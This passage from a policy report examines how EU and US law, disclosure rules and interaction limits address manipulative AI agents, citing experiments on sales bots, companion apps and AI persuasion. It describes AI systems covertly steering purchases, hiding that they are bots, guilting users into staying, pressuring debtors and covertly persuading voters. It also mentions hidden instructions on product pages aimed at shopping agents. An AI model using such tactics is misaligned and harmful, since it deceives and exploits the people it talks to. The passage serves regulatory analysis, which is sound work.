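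- The technique aims to distort someone's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, the person takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation, a group that could include many debtors. This ban also applies only when the harm is significant.

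The harm threshold excludes most of the effects that experiments in this field have found. A shopper whom a chatbot steers to a slightly less enjoyable e-book loses a couple of dollars at most, and a companion app's user loses a minute. An AI collector that frightened someone into handing over the rent would be much more likely to meet the threshold. Akbulut and colleagues point out that small harms to individuals can add up to a large harm to society. If an assistant cost each of a million users $7, a regulator could argue that the $7 million total was significant harm to a group, but it is unclear whether a court would agree.

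EU consumer law sets a lower threshold because it doesn't require proof of significant harm. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has been central to that law since 2005, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Digital Fairness Act*. Under the Directive's general test, a practice is unfair if the trader falls short of the care and honesty that consumers can reasonably expect, and the practice is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour.

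The directive also bans misleading and aggressive practices, which covers several of the hard cases. A factually accurate statement can still be misleading if it is likely to deceive the average consumer, and the directive's planned replacement keeps this rule, according to Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026). For example, a true remark about lawsuits could be misleading if it made them seem likely. Leaving out important information or concealing a commercial purpose can also be misleading. Aggressive practices include harassment and undue influence, which means that a trader uses a position of power to pressure a consumer.

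An annex lists practices that are always unfair. Traders may not falsely say that an offer will last only a very short time in order to get an immediate decision. They may not give customers the impression that they can't leave the premises without signing, or tell them that the seller's job depends on the sale. These bans were written long before chatbots could use such tactics, but an AI sales agent has to follow them just as a human salesperson does.

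American law has a similar structure. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair and deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. In a 1980 policy statement, the Commission wrote that a small harm to many people can be substantial, which favours a case like the $7 loss more than the AI Act seems to. It also wrote that emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair, so a process harm on its own would rarely be enough.

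Congress has set stricter rules for some trades. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act forbids collectors who work for other companies to harass debtors or threaten action that they can't legally take or don't intend to take. An AI caller that threatened a lawsuit that nobody planned to file would break this rule, whatever tone of voice it used.

These consumer laws all deal with commerce, so they don't cover an agent that texts voters for a campaign, even if it makes the same appeals to guilt or urgency. In the EU, Article 5 could in principle apply to such an agent, but someone would have to show that a manipulated vote or opinion caused significant harm.

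### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the 2005 directive. The proposal is not yet law, and Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) notes that the European Parliament and the Council may still change its wording. The rules would apply a year after the final version enters into force.

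Article 10 would ban dark patterns, which are online interfaces that deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) counts ten specific dark patterns that would be unfair in all circumstances, among 52 banned practices in total. Several of them are things that a sales agent might say. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *European Commission Proposes Major Reform Of Consumer Protection Law* (2026), they include:

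- false or persistent claims that a product is scarce or popular
- presenting the choice not to buy as the wrong one
- repeatedly asking consumers to reconsider a decision they have already made
- making it disproportionately difficult to refuse or withdraw.

If the word "persistent" stays in the rule, a sales agent that truthfully mentioned low stock five times in one chat would break it. The rule would then go further than most rules on pressure, which depend on some falsehood. Other summaries, such as Cyprus Mail's *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps* (2026), mention only fake or misleading claims, and negotiators could still narrow the wording.

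The proposal also covers AI agents that buy on a consumer's behalf, in Article 26, which William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) considers the most important provision for AI companies. On first use, consumers would choose whether to confirm every purchase, only some (for example, those above a certain price) or none. If the agent's provider was paid for suggesting a product, or had another conflict of interest, the agent would have to say so and ask for confirmation every time, even if the consumer had chosen not to confirm any purchases. This rule is aimed at the kind of hidden promotion tested in the e-book experiment.

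Article 17 would be the main rule for companion apps. It would give consumers the right to switch off features that simulate a personal relationship to keep them engaged, including persistent prompts to keep talking to an automated system. In many cases, a plea not to leave would therefore remain legal unless the user had switched it off. The same plea might be illegal when someone cancels a paid subscription. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Publishes Long-awaited Digital Fairness Act* (2026) gives even "We're sad to see you go" as an example of banned shaming. Some members of the European Parliament want addictive features to be off by default. One of them, Kathleen Van Brempt, said in The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* that a switch in the settings puts all the responsibility on the user.

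The proposal has several gaps. Article 10 concerns online interfaces, and a telephone call from an AI agent may not count as one, although the general rules on misleading and aggressive selling would still apply to the call. Article 26 doesn't cover financial services. Suppliers who bargain with a retailer's AI agent would get no protection, because the proposal covers only dealings between businesses and consumers. William Fry points out that Article 10 doesn't mention merchants who manipulate the buyer's agent, for instance with instructions hidden on a product page. Whether the general rules cover this depends on whether an agent's decision counts as the consumer's.

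### Are bans on tactics too vague to enforce?

Companies can reasonably complain that they can't obey a ban on manipulation if nobody can say what manipulation is. In *The Digital Fairness Act*, the trade association techUK calls Article 10's general definition "somewhat vague". El-Sayed and colleagues admit that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, because many conversations contain both. Their example is a fitness coach who cites good medical evidence and also shames the client about their body.

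A broad enough definition would also cover almost everything a chatbot writes. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated conversations in which people asked five AI models for information or advice. Of 7,657 replies the models wrote without being told to persuade, all but three contained at least one persuasion technique from a standard list of 40. Logical appeals appeared in 69% of replies, and framing (presenting information from a particular angle) in 34%. Of the replies people wrote to similar questions on Reddit, 63% contained at least one technique. A ban on "persuasive techniques" or "framing" would therefore be unworkable, because it would prohibit many helpful answers.

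The usual reply is to list specific tactics. Poungpeth and colleagues' results also support this approach, because threats and time pressure were rare or absent in the models' ordinary replies. A rule against these tactics would hardly affect normal use, and finding them in a sales agent's transcripts would suggest that its instructions or training had caused them.

People can also recognise specific tactics fairly consistently. When De Freitas and colleagues sorted the companion apps' farewells into six defined categories, the two coders reached agreement scores of 0.91 to 1, where 1 is perfect. The coders were two of the researchers and had devised the categories themselves, so outside inspectors would probably be somewhat less consistent. Still, most readers of a transcript would agree on whether the agent said it would be hurt if the user left.

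But a list would miss the book-selling chatbots' lukewarm descriptions and the adjustable harshness of the debt collector Zoey. Agents trained on sales results may also move from listed tactics to unlisted ones without anyone having planned it. The Commission therefore wants the power to add new dark patterns without a full legislative process.

The EU is therefore likely to keep a general ban alongside the list. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, asked for both in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It also wants businesses to have to prove compliance once consumers have pointed to possible misconduct. That would help especially with AI agents, since the deployer has all the transcripts and the consumer has at most one. The DSA Observatory (2026), an academic project on EU platform law, wants the general ban to state explicitly that exploiting consumers' digital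 vulnerability is unfair. This would cover more of the subtle cases but bring back some of the vagueness.

Regulators could sensibly use the list for routine checks and fines, and the general ban for serious cases in which they can compare many conversations. "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" would be a good test of this system. It contains no lie, threat or insult, and a human shop assistant might say it to a customer at the door, but it was the most effective farewell that De Freitas and colleagues tried. One such sentence is hardly worth an investigation, but a regulator could name and ban the tactic of saying it to every customer who tries to leave when the agent has nothing to add.

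## Does it protect people to be told that they are dealing with an AI?

The ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling "real estate assistant" raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026) describes a radio host in Brisbane who needed several minutes to realise that "Daniel", who had called her about property, was an AI agent. A rule requiring the agent to say so at the start would have spared her the confusion. Whether it would also have made her harder to persuade may depend on what else the agent had to reveal.

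An agent can disclose that it is an AI, whom it works for, what it is trying to achieve, and what information it has about the person. An AI debt collector that disclosed all four might open a call by saying that it is an AI working for a bank, that it is calling to get a promise of payment today, and that it has seen three years of the debtor's repayments. Most laws about AI agents require them to disclose only that they are AIs, and most experiments test only that disclosure.

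### Announcing a sales bot

In the best-known experiment, *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to a sales call from a bot or a human. A bot that didn't reveal it was a bot sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When the bot said it was a bot before the conversation, purchases fell by almost 80%.

Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt, and their calls were much shorter. They considered the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was just as competent as the bot that didn't disclose its identity. Luo told the Fox School of Business (2020) that people also had no problem being rude to it. Disclosure had a weaker effect when it came later in the call, and among customers who had used AI before.

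That last result is one reason to doubt that the 80% figure still holds, because far more people have used AI now. The bots of 2019 also made highly structured calls, so customers were often right to expect a clumsy conversation, whereas current agents can respond to whatever the customer says.

A later experiment, reported in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026), found a much smaller effect. In calls to 11,000 truck drivers on a Chinese freight platform, disclosing that the caller was a bot reduced the response rate by about 11%. The article appeared in January 2026, but its identification number suggests that the manuscript dates from 2022, so these were probably older bots too. Responding to an offer of work takes less commitment than buying a loan, which could explain part of the difference.

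Firms now run sales agents that disclose that they are AI. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) describes a field trial in which two AI agents sold on commercial websites. Both identified themselves as AI in the greeting and whenever a visitor asked, so the trial can't show how many sales were lost because of the disclosure. Nobody seems to have repeated Luo and colleagues' experiment with a current voice agent. An announcement probably still reduces a cold caller's sales, but the 80% figure is a poor guide to the size of the drop.

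### Labels on written messages

Labels have had much less effect on written political arguments. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Everyone assigned the same policy read the same text. One group was told that an expert AI model had written it, another that a human policy expert had, and a third was not told who wrote it.

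The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed that increase by 0.11 points compared with no label, with a confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. Compared with the human label, the AI label reduced the increase by about one point, which could easily be due to chance. The labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

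People noticed the AI label, since 94.6% of those who saw it believed that an AI was the author, compared with 31% of those who saw no label. The label therefore changed what most readers believed about the author, but not what they thought of the argument. Older people, however, reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human one.

The experiment's design probably made the label less likely to have an effect. The label described the AI as an expert, which may have reassured readers, and the messages relied on evidence, which people can find convincing whoever presents it. Gallegos and colleagues think a label might matter more for personal stories or human-sounding appeals. They collected the data in July 2024, and opinions of AI may have changed since.

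Other studies have found that people judge a message or its source more harshly when they think it comes from an AI. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes one experiment in which people found arguments labelled as AI significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human. In another, people disliked vaccine messages more when they thought an AI had written them. In a third, people rated the AI as less competent but were just as willing to follow its advice.

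The studies may conflict largely because they measured different things. Someone can rate an argument as unpersuasive because an AI wrote it and still agree with it a little more after reading it. For a regulator who wants to limit influence, the change in attitude matters more than the rating. Many participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments on the American election also shifted their views, even though they knew they were talking to an AI that would try to persuade them.

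The sales calls were also easier to leave than the written messages. A customer can hang up, while participants in a paid survey read to the end however the message is labelled. Disclosure may therefore work mainly by shortening the conversation, and may do little for people who stay.

### Whom the agent works for, and what it wants

The closest test of telling people whom an AI agent works for is the book-selling experiment, in which a warning and "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the share of people who chose a sponsored book. The labels showed that someone had paid, and naming the publisher would probably not have added much.

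Telling people whom an AI works for can also make them more generous. In Fu and colleagues' bargaining experiment, participants accepted more low offers from an AI when another participant might receive its earnings. A charity's agent therefore has good reason to say whom it works for, and a debt collector's agent might gain from mentioning a small family firm. This disclosure helps people decide whom to hold responsible, but it doesn't necessarily make them more guarded.

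Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, tested how people react to being told an agent's purpose. They asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name a political or social issue that mattered to them. Each person then read one of four descriptions, chosen at random, of a campaign that took a different position on that issue. The campaign used either a human or an AI chatbot, and aimed either to inform people or to persuade them.

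The table shows how much each feature changed the average answer on a seven-point scale, with the American figure first and the British one second.

| Outcome | Chatbot instead of human | Persuading instead of informing |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | 0.02 / −0.03 (neither significant) | −0.18 (not significant) / −0.23 |
| Feeling that it threatens one's freedom | +0.19 / +0.27 | +0.87 / +0.79 |
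| Acceptability | −0.58 / −0.55 | −0.50 / −0.57 |
| Positive impact | −0.44 / −0.31 | −0.30 / −0.31 |
| Intention to avoid campaigns in future | +0.38 / +0.50 | +0.42 / +0.56 |
| Negative view of the organisations behind it | +0.55 / +0.48 | +0.38 / +0.40 |

People disapproved of campaigning by chatbot and thought less of the organisations that did it, but they were just as willing to take part. Disclosure could therefore harm a campaign's reputation somewhat without deterring voters from taking part. This seems to conflict with the shorter calls in Luo and colleagues' experiment, though it is easier to say you would talk to a chatbot than to stay on the phone with one.

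Stating the aim to persuade increased people's feeling that their freedom was threatened about three times as much as stating that the speaker was an AI in Britain, and more than four times as much in the United States. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch explain this by reactance, the urge to resist when someone seems to be restricting one's choices. They cite older research in which warning people that a message was meant to persuade them made the message less persuasive. So if disclosure is meant to put people on their guard, telling them that the speaker wants to change their minds looks more promising than telling them that it is an AI.

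The researchers had expected the two disclosures to reinforce each other, so that people would react especially badly to a persuasive chatbot. They found no such pattern in the United States. In Britain, the two disclosures together had less effect on four of the six outcomes than their separate effects would suggest, perhaps because people who already disliked the outreach had less room to dislike it more.

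Participants read about the contact for roughly 20 seconds and then only imagined it. Nobody talked to a chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show whether the people who felt threatened would have been harder to persuade. The campaign also always opposed participants on something they cared about. A shopper who has asked an assistant for help may feel much less threatened on learning that it is meant to sell something.

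### What the agent knows

There is least evidence on the fourth kind of disclosure, telling people what an agent knows about them. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes experiments in which AI-written messages matched to the reader's personality seemed about as persuasive when readers knew that an AI had written them. But those readers were not told about the personality profile used to match the messages. Nobody seems to have told people what an agent knew about them and then measured whether they bought less or conceded less.

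Telling people what an agent knows about them could matter a lot in bargaining. A buyer who learns that the seller's agent has seen her budget has good reason to find another seller. Being told that the agent is an AI gives her no information about the price she is likely to get. A debtor who learns that the collector has estimated how much he can afford might respond differently to the first instalment it proposes.

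A deployer can also limit what the agent finds out about people. *Selling in the Wild* describes a trial in which the sales agent did not ask for or infer a visitor's age, health or financial hardship. Such a limit protects even people who never read a notice, though it would make little sense for a debt-collection agent, which has to know whether someone can pay.

### A warning at the moment of manipulation

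All these disclosures come before the persuasion starts, when people don't yet know which sentences to watch for. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a warning works better at the moment a chatbot tries to steer someone.

In one study, 150 Americans used a chatbot running on GPT-4o to plan a week in Paris and then research a presentation on social media. The chatbot had instructions to use a manipulative technique in ten of its 28 turns. It flattered the user, favoured a brand, claimed to have human memories, raised a topic the user hadn't asked about, or encouraged something harmful. After each attempt, the participant had to make a choice, such as whether to accept the chatbot's suggestion.

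In one case, the chatbot called a hotel "a boutique gem" and described it warmly in two or three sentences, but gave a second hotel only one plain sentence. The favoured hotel cost more and had lower Google ratings. Both hotels were real, and participants could look them up.

A second AI model, separate from the chatbot, read every turn. When it detected manipulation, an animated dog beside the chat barked, named the suspected technique and posed a question about the exchange. The dog didn't tell the participant what to choose. Chance assigned 30 people to each of five groups:

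| Group | Choices that followed the chatbot's steer | p-value compared with no protection |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 71.7% | – |
| Briefing on the five techniques beforehand | 60.0% | 0.073 |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of one | 59.3% | 0.073 |
| Warning at the moment, which people could dismiss | 53.7% | 0.004 |
| Warning at the moment, with a compulsory written reply | 63.0% | 0.147 |

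The p-value, adjusted here for the number of comparisons, is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the protection did nothing. Only the dismissible warning had a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, and it reduced compliance by 18 percentage points. Half of the unprotected group chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who got this warning.

The other three results don't show that briefings and compulsory replies are useless. The two briefings reduced compliance by about 12 points, and with 30 people per group such an effect can easily fail to reach statistical significance. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people in which such briefings helped people tell reliable from unreliable content, though mostly in material that wasn't interactive. The dismissible warning was also not significantly better than the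 one with a compulsory reply. The researchers had expected the compulsory reply to work best, but it clearly did not, perhaps because typing a reply several times in one conversation becomes a chore.

People who resisted the chatbot often didn't report noticing manipulation. Participants could flag any message they thought manipulative, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. The dismissible warning changed people's choices without increasing flagging or their later awareness of manipulation. A regulator who tested the warning by asking people whether they had noticed manipulation would have concluded that it failed.

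General wariness may explain part of the effect. By the researchers' error counts, the dog barked about 13 times per person in the successful group, and roughly a third of the barks came at turns with no scripted manipulation. So many alarms might make people refuse all suggestions, including good ones. Most of the choices were also minor and imaginary, and people who use the monitor for months may learn to ignore it.

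A seller has little reason to install such a monitor, so it would have to come from somebody else, for instance as a browser extension. It would also have to recognise the persuasion technique being used. This monitor looked for five kinds of manipulation and would not have detected a rapid series of accurate claims, which seems to be what makes AI most persuasive in text.

### What the rules in force reveal

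Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to design AI systems so that people learn they are dealing with an AI by the first interaction at the latest. Providers are the firms that put a system on the market or into service under their own name. The duty does not apply if it is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and attentive person that they are dealing with an AI. An amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems but not this one.

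Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), AI agents, including those that negotiate or conclude contracts, should disclose both that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle whether Article 50 of the AI Act requires the second disclosure.

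Under the guidelines, an agent on the phone should say explicitly at the start of the call that it is an AI, and a tone alone is not enough. A notice in the terms and conditions doesn't count, nor does a vague word such as "assistant", so the American campaign bots that call themselves a "digital assistant" would probably not comply in Europe. A message that a human has properly reviewed and sent needs no label, but the duty to disclose still applies if a human merely could step in.

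Article 50 also protects people who bargain for a business. A supplier's sales manager who negotiates with a retailer's agent is entitled to know that it is an AI, even though consumer law would not help her. If the supplier also uses an agent and no person takes part, the duty to disclose does not apply.

Article 50 requires little disclosure of the information an agent has about a person. Deployers must tell people when a system uses biometric data, such as the voice or face, to infer their emotions or to sort them into categories such as age or sex. A debt collector would have to tell people if its agent inferred stress from their voices, but not if it inferred stress from their typed words.

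California's bot law is older and narrower. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* forbids using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity, but only if the purpose is to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication in order to sell something or influence a vote. A prosecutor would have to prove intent to deceive about the content as well as intent to mislead about the identity, so an agent that never mentions being an AI and makes only true claims might well be legal. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under this section.

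The California Legislature's *California § 17940* (2018) also defines a bot as an automated online account, so it probably doesn't cover an ordinary phone call. A bill to change the disclosure rules has been stuck in committee since August 2025, according to CalMatters' *AB 410* (2025).

In September 2026 California added a stricter law for large companies. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), forbids businesses with over $500 million in annual revenue to present a customer service chatbot as human. If a reasonable person would probably be misled, the business must also disclose that the chatbot is artificial. The disclosure must be in the medium of the conversation, so a caller has to hear it. The law covers prospective customers, and so many AI sales agents, but not political campaigns or smaller firms. Penalties reach $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later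 one, and only public prosecutors can enforce the law.

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, as amended in 2025, generally requires a business to disclose its use of AI only when a consumer clearly asks whether they are dealing with one. Members of licensed professions must disclose it unprompted at the start of high-risk conversations, such as those that involve personal financial or medical advice. Maine's 2025 law requires a business to give a clear and conspicuous notice if its chatbot could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking that it is human, even if the consumer doesn't ask.

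| Rule | That it is an AI | Whom it works for | What it wants | What it knows | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Yes, unless obvious | Yes, in the Commission's non-binding reading | No | Only that it uses the voice or face to infer emotions or categories such as age | By the first interaction |
| California bot law | Yes, as a way to avoid liability | No | No | No | No fixed moment |
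| California AB 1609 | Yes, if people would probably be misled | No | No | No | No fixed moment |
| Utah | Yes, mostly on request | No | No | No | When asked; at the start for some professionals |
| Maine | Yes, if people could be misled | No | No | No | No fixed moment |
| US federal rules on artificial voices | No | Yes | No | No | At the start of the message |

None of the AI laws requires an agent to state its aim, although that disclosure made people feel more threatened than any other in Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's experiment. Older American rules written for human callers do require it. Telemarketers must promptly say that they are calling to sell something, and debt collectors who work for others must say that they are trying to collect a debt. These rules also apply to AI agents that do the same jobs. No comparable rule requires a shopping assistant to disclose that it is trying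 to get the customer to pick a particular book.

People may also not notice required disclosures. Aissist, a company that sells customer service agents, cites a survey by the communications firm Twilio in which 81% of brands said their AI identifies itself immediately, but only 22% of consumers said it does. The companies may be exaggerating, or customers may miss or forget the disclosure. The European Commission warns of "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring notices that appear everywhere.

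### Consent before an AI calls

American law on phone calls relies more on permission than on disclosure. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. A caller who uses one therefore generally needs the prior consent of the person called, and the message must begin by identifying the business responsible for the call.

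The ruling doesn't require the agent to say that it is an AI. In August 2024 the Commission proposed requiring this, both when a business asks for consent and at the start of each call. Courts may disagree with the Commission's reading of the Act, because the Supreme Court decided in June 2025 that federal district courts don't have to follow its interpretations.

*AI Cold Calling in 2026*, a guide by CallSphere, which sells AI callers, tells customers that they may call only business numbers and people who have consented. The advice about business numbers is risky because the Act's restriction on calls to mobile phones has no general exception for them.

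An unusual California rule, summarised in the California Assembly's *AB 410* analysis, requires an unrecorded, natural voice to speak before an automated call plays its recording. The voice must state the nature of the call, name the business and ask whether the person consents to hear the message. This would reveal whom the caller represents and, roughly, the purpose of the call. But the rule refers to prerecorded messages, so it is unclear whether it covers an AI that generates its sentences during the call.

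Requiring consent has an advantage over requiring disclosure because people decide before the agent can argue with them. But many consent by ticking a box on a form months earlier, without thinking of an AI that can negotiate. Borrowers who give a lender their phone number have usually consented to calls about that debt. A consent requirement therefore protects people much more from cold calls than from an AI debt collector such as Zoey.

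The ruling on artificial voices also doesn't cover text messages, so it doesn't apply to the AI agents that text voters for American campaigns.

### When disclosure puts people off

Disclosure can harm people if it leads them to turn away an agent that has something worthwhile to offer. A truck driver who ignores a call because it comes from a bot may miss a well-paid load. In their hiring experiment, Jabarian and Henkel found that applicants interviewed by an AI voice agent were also more likely to start the job and stay in it, with no decline in the productivity of those hired. An applicant who hung up because the interviewer was an AI would have given up a better chance of a job.

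The duty to disclose also applies to agents that work for consumers. Under the European guidelines, an agent that phones a company to negotiate a cheaper subscription should tell the employee that it is an AI. In Godazgar and colleagues' experiment, people whom others mistook for AI earned about 18% less than the rest. Disclosure might therefore cost the customer part of the discount while protecting an employee who has little at stake.

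In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the bot that didn't disclose it was a bot sold more by leaving customers with a false belief about who was calling. This weakens the argument, sometimes made by businesses, that lost sales are a reason not to disclose. Some of the customers who refused the announced bot probably missed a good loan, and others avoided a debt they didn't need, but both were counted as lost sales.

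A better approach is to disclose and then reduce the needless part of the drop in response. Disclosing late in the call helped in 2019, but European law now rules it out. Xu and colleagues found that interjections and filler words made drivers more likely to respond and offset the effect of disclosure. This is good for drivers who want the work, but a deployer could use the same method to make people forget the disclosure. A debtor who hears "I'm an AI" and then ten minutes of hesitations and sympathetic sighs may be influenced more by the sighs than by knowing it is an AI.

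Explaining why a firm uses an AI seems less likely to mislead anyone. Grabe and Lübke (2025), in *Justification for AI Use*, registered a trial in which an AI agent phones a technology company's customers to arrange appointments. Some customers also hear a sentence justifying the use of an AI for this task, to test whether it makes them more willing to accept the AI.

Disclosure is also more useful if people can act on it without losing the service. AB 1609 requires large companies to let customers ask for a human during business hours, and to make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or offer an appointment within one business day. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) explains the demand for this bluntly, saying of AI chatbots that "everybody hates them". The human may still be a pushy salesperson, but probably can't make claims as fast as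 the AI.

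## Would limits on length, speed and repeat contact help?

An AI agent can disclose everything about itself and still answer each message with 300 words in under a second. Interaction limits would directly restrict how much it says, how fast it replies and how often it makes contact. Regulators have long applied some of these limits to human debt collectors and telemarketers, and a few governments now apply others to AI companions. How much such limits would weaken an AI persuader depends on what they restrict and how strictly.

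### Six quantities a rule could limit

| Limit | Example | Purpose | How an agent could still get its way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message length | 60 words per message | To stop an agent making more claims than a person can weigh | Denser messages, or more of them |
| Reply speed | A minute's wait before each reply | To slow a conversation that leaves no time to think | Longer messages |
| Number of turns | Ten replies per conversation | To stop an agent wearing down someone who has refused | Its best arguments first |
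| Session time | 20 minutes | To prevent tiredness and lost track of time | More words per minute |
| Hours of contact | 8 a.m. to 9 p.m. | To protect sleep and private time | More contact during the day |
| Repeat attempts | Three calls a week | To prevent harassment, and the renewal of an effect that would otherwise fade | Another phone number or channel |

Slowing an AI's replies can make a limit on session length matter more. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiment, the slowed AI waited 92 seconds before each reply and gave an average of 6.4 replies, so people spent almost ten minutes waiting. The unrestricted AI replied at once, and someone who reads 240 words a minute could finish everything it wrote in eight minutes. A ten-minute limit on sessions would therefore have restricted the slowed AI more, although it was the less persuasive of the two.

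### What a cap on length and speed would achieve

The same experiment gives a rough idea of how much influence a strict cap would remove:

| | Unrestricted AI | Slowed AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per reply | 294 | 55 | −81% |
| Turns | 6.5 | 6.4 | −2% |
| Words per conversation | about 1,910 | about 350 | −82% |
| Checkable claims per conversation | about 37 | about 12 | −68% |
| Persuasive effect (points) | 13.9 | 9.7 | −30% |

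When Hackenburg and colleagues cut the AI's word count by more than four-fifths and also delayed its replies, its effect fell by 30% (4.2 of 13.9 points). Either change or both could have caused the drop.

Part of the explanation may be that the shorter messages were denser. The unrestricted AI made about 19 checkable claims per 1,000 words and the slowed one about 34, so the number of claims fell less than the number of words. The returns to extra claims also seem to diminish. If claims are what persuades, and each halving of their number costs the same number of points, the cost per halving is

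4.2 / log₂(37 / 12) ≈ 2.6 points.

On this assumption, a moderate cap that halved the number of claims would reduce the AI's effect by about a fifth. Halving the effect would take a cap of about six claims per conversation, less than one per reply. These estimates extrapolate from only two averages, and even a cap of six might be too loose, since the coached debaters achieved 9.7 points with four or five claims.

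A milder cap on length may not make an AI less persuasive. In *Just the Facts* (2026), by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, Americans named a conspiracy theory they believed, and GPT-4 argued against it in three messages. When the researchers told it to be as brief as possible while still being persuasive, it wrote 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226 and made 17.7 claims instead of 26.2. The short version reduced people's belief by 13.8 points on a 100-point scale, and the long version by 10.9.

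That difference could easily be due to chance, and the experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 to 7 points. The results are compatible with the short version being anywhere from 1.5 points weaker to 6.9 points stronger. By the calculation above, losing a third of the claims should have made it about 1.5 points weaker, which is at the edge of that range.

The model presumably dropped its weakest material first, and any agent with a word limit would have reason to do the same. A limit therefore won't weaken an agent much unless it is tight enough to force out good arguments too.

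Word limits may matter even less when an agent asks people to act, for example by donating or paying. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations full of information were less effective at changing behaviour than at changing attitudes, so the agent may lose little if a limit forces it to make fewer claims.

### Do later turns add much?

A cap on the number of turns would have to be very strict to have a large effect, and even a limit of one reply would leave an agent with perhaps two-thirds of its influence. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, a static 200-word message had 66% to 71% of the effect of a conversation with the same model. Costello and colleagues found that a single message tailored to the person's belief had 79% of the effect of a conversation.

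Studies that measured opinions during the conversation also suggest that the early turns matter most. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), participants reported after each of five turns how far they accepted what an AI was urging. In the ordinary version, acceptance rose after the first turn but did not differ significantly between turns three and four or between four and five. It rose more sharply when participants also saw another AI agent give in to the persuader. A cap on one agent's turns wouldn't prevent this, because the second agent could do some of the persuading.

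*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) covers much longer conversations. The share of people who changed their position, or how strongly they held it, fell towards zero as the conversations continued. From turn 21 on, most people's positions stayed fixed, though a few still changed.

People differ in ways these averages don't show. Moore and colleagues asked people what they believed at each turn of 255 four-turn conversations and found that their beliefs changed in quite different ways. Someone who resists for ten turns and then gives in would hardly affect an average, but may be the person a cap should protect. A better test would randomly assign conversations to end after two turns or ten, and nobody seems to have done this.

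Late in a conversation, people may disclose personal information that a deployer could use afterwards. The woman who told a campaign's texting agent about her parents' racism did so after 30 to 45 minutes. People may also give in to repeated requests. A debtor who has refused four times may agree the fifth time only to end the call. Limiting how often an agent can ask again after a refusal would address this more directly than limiting turns, and would let someone with many questions keep talking.

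### Contact over weeks

Eight weeks of contact can have far less effect than one conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

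The covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. People probably rarely talk to a chatbot about economic policy, so eight weeks of use may have included only a few minutes of persuasion. The open conversation also came last, so its effect had less time to fade.

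Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political risk, because a chatbot can't force people into an openly persuasive conversation. The result gives regulators a reason not to treat total time with an AI as a measure of its influence. It applies less to AI sales agents and debt collectors, which bring up their subject in every conversation. A one-point shift could also matter in a close election if a chatbot produced it in all of its hundreds of millions of users.

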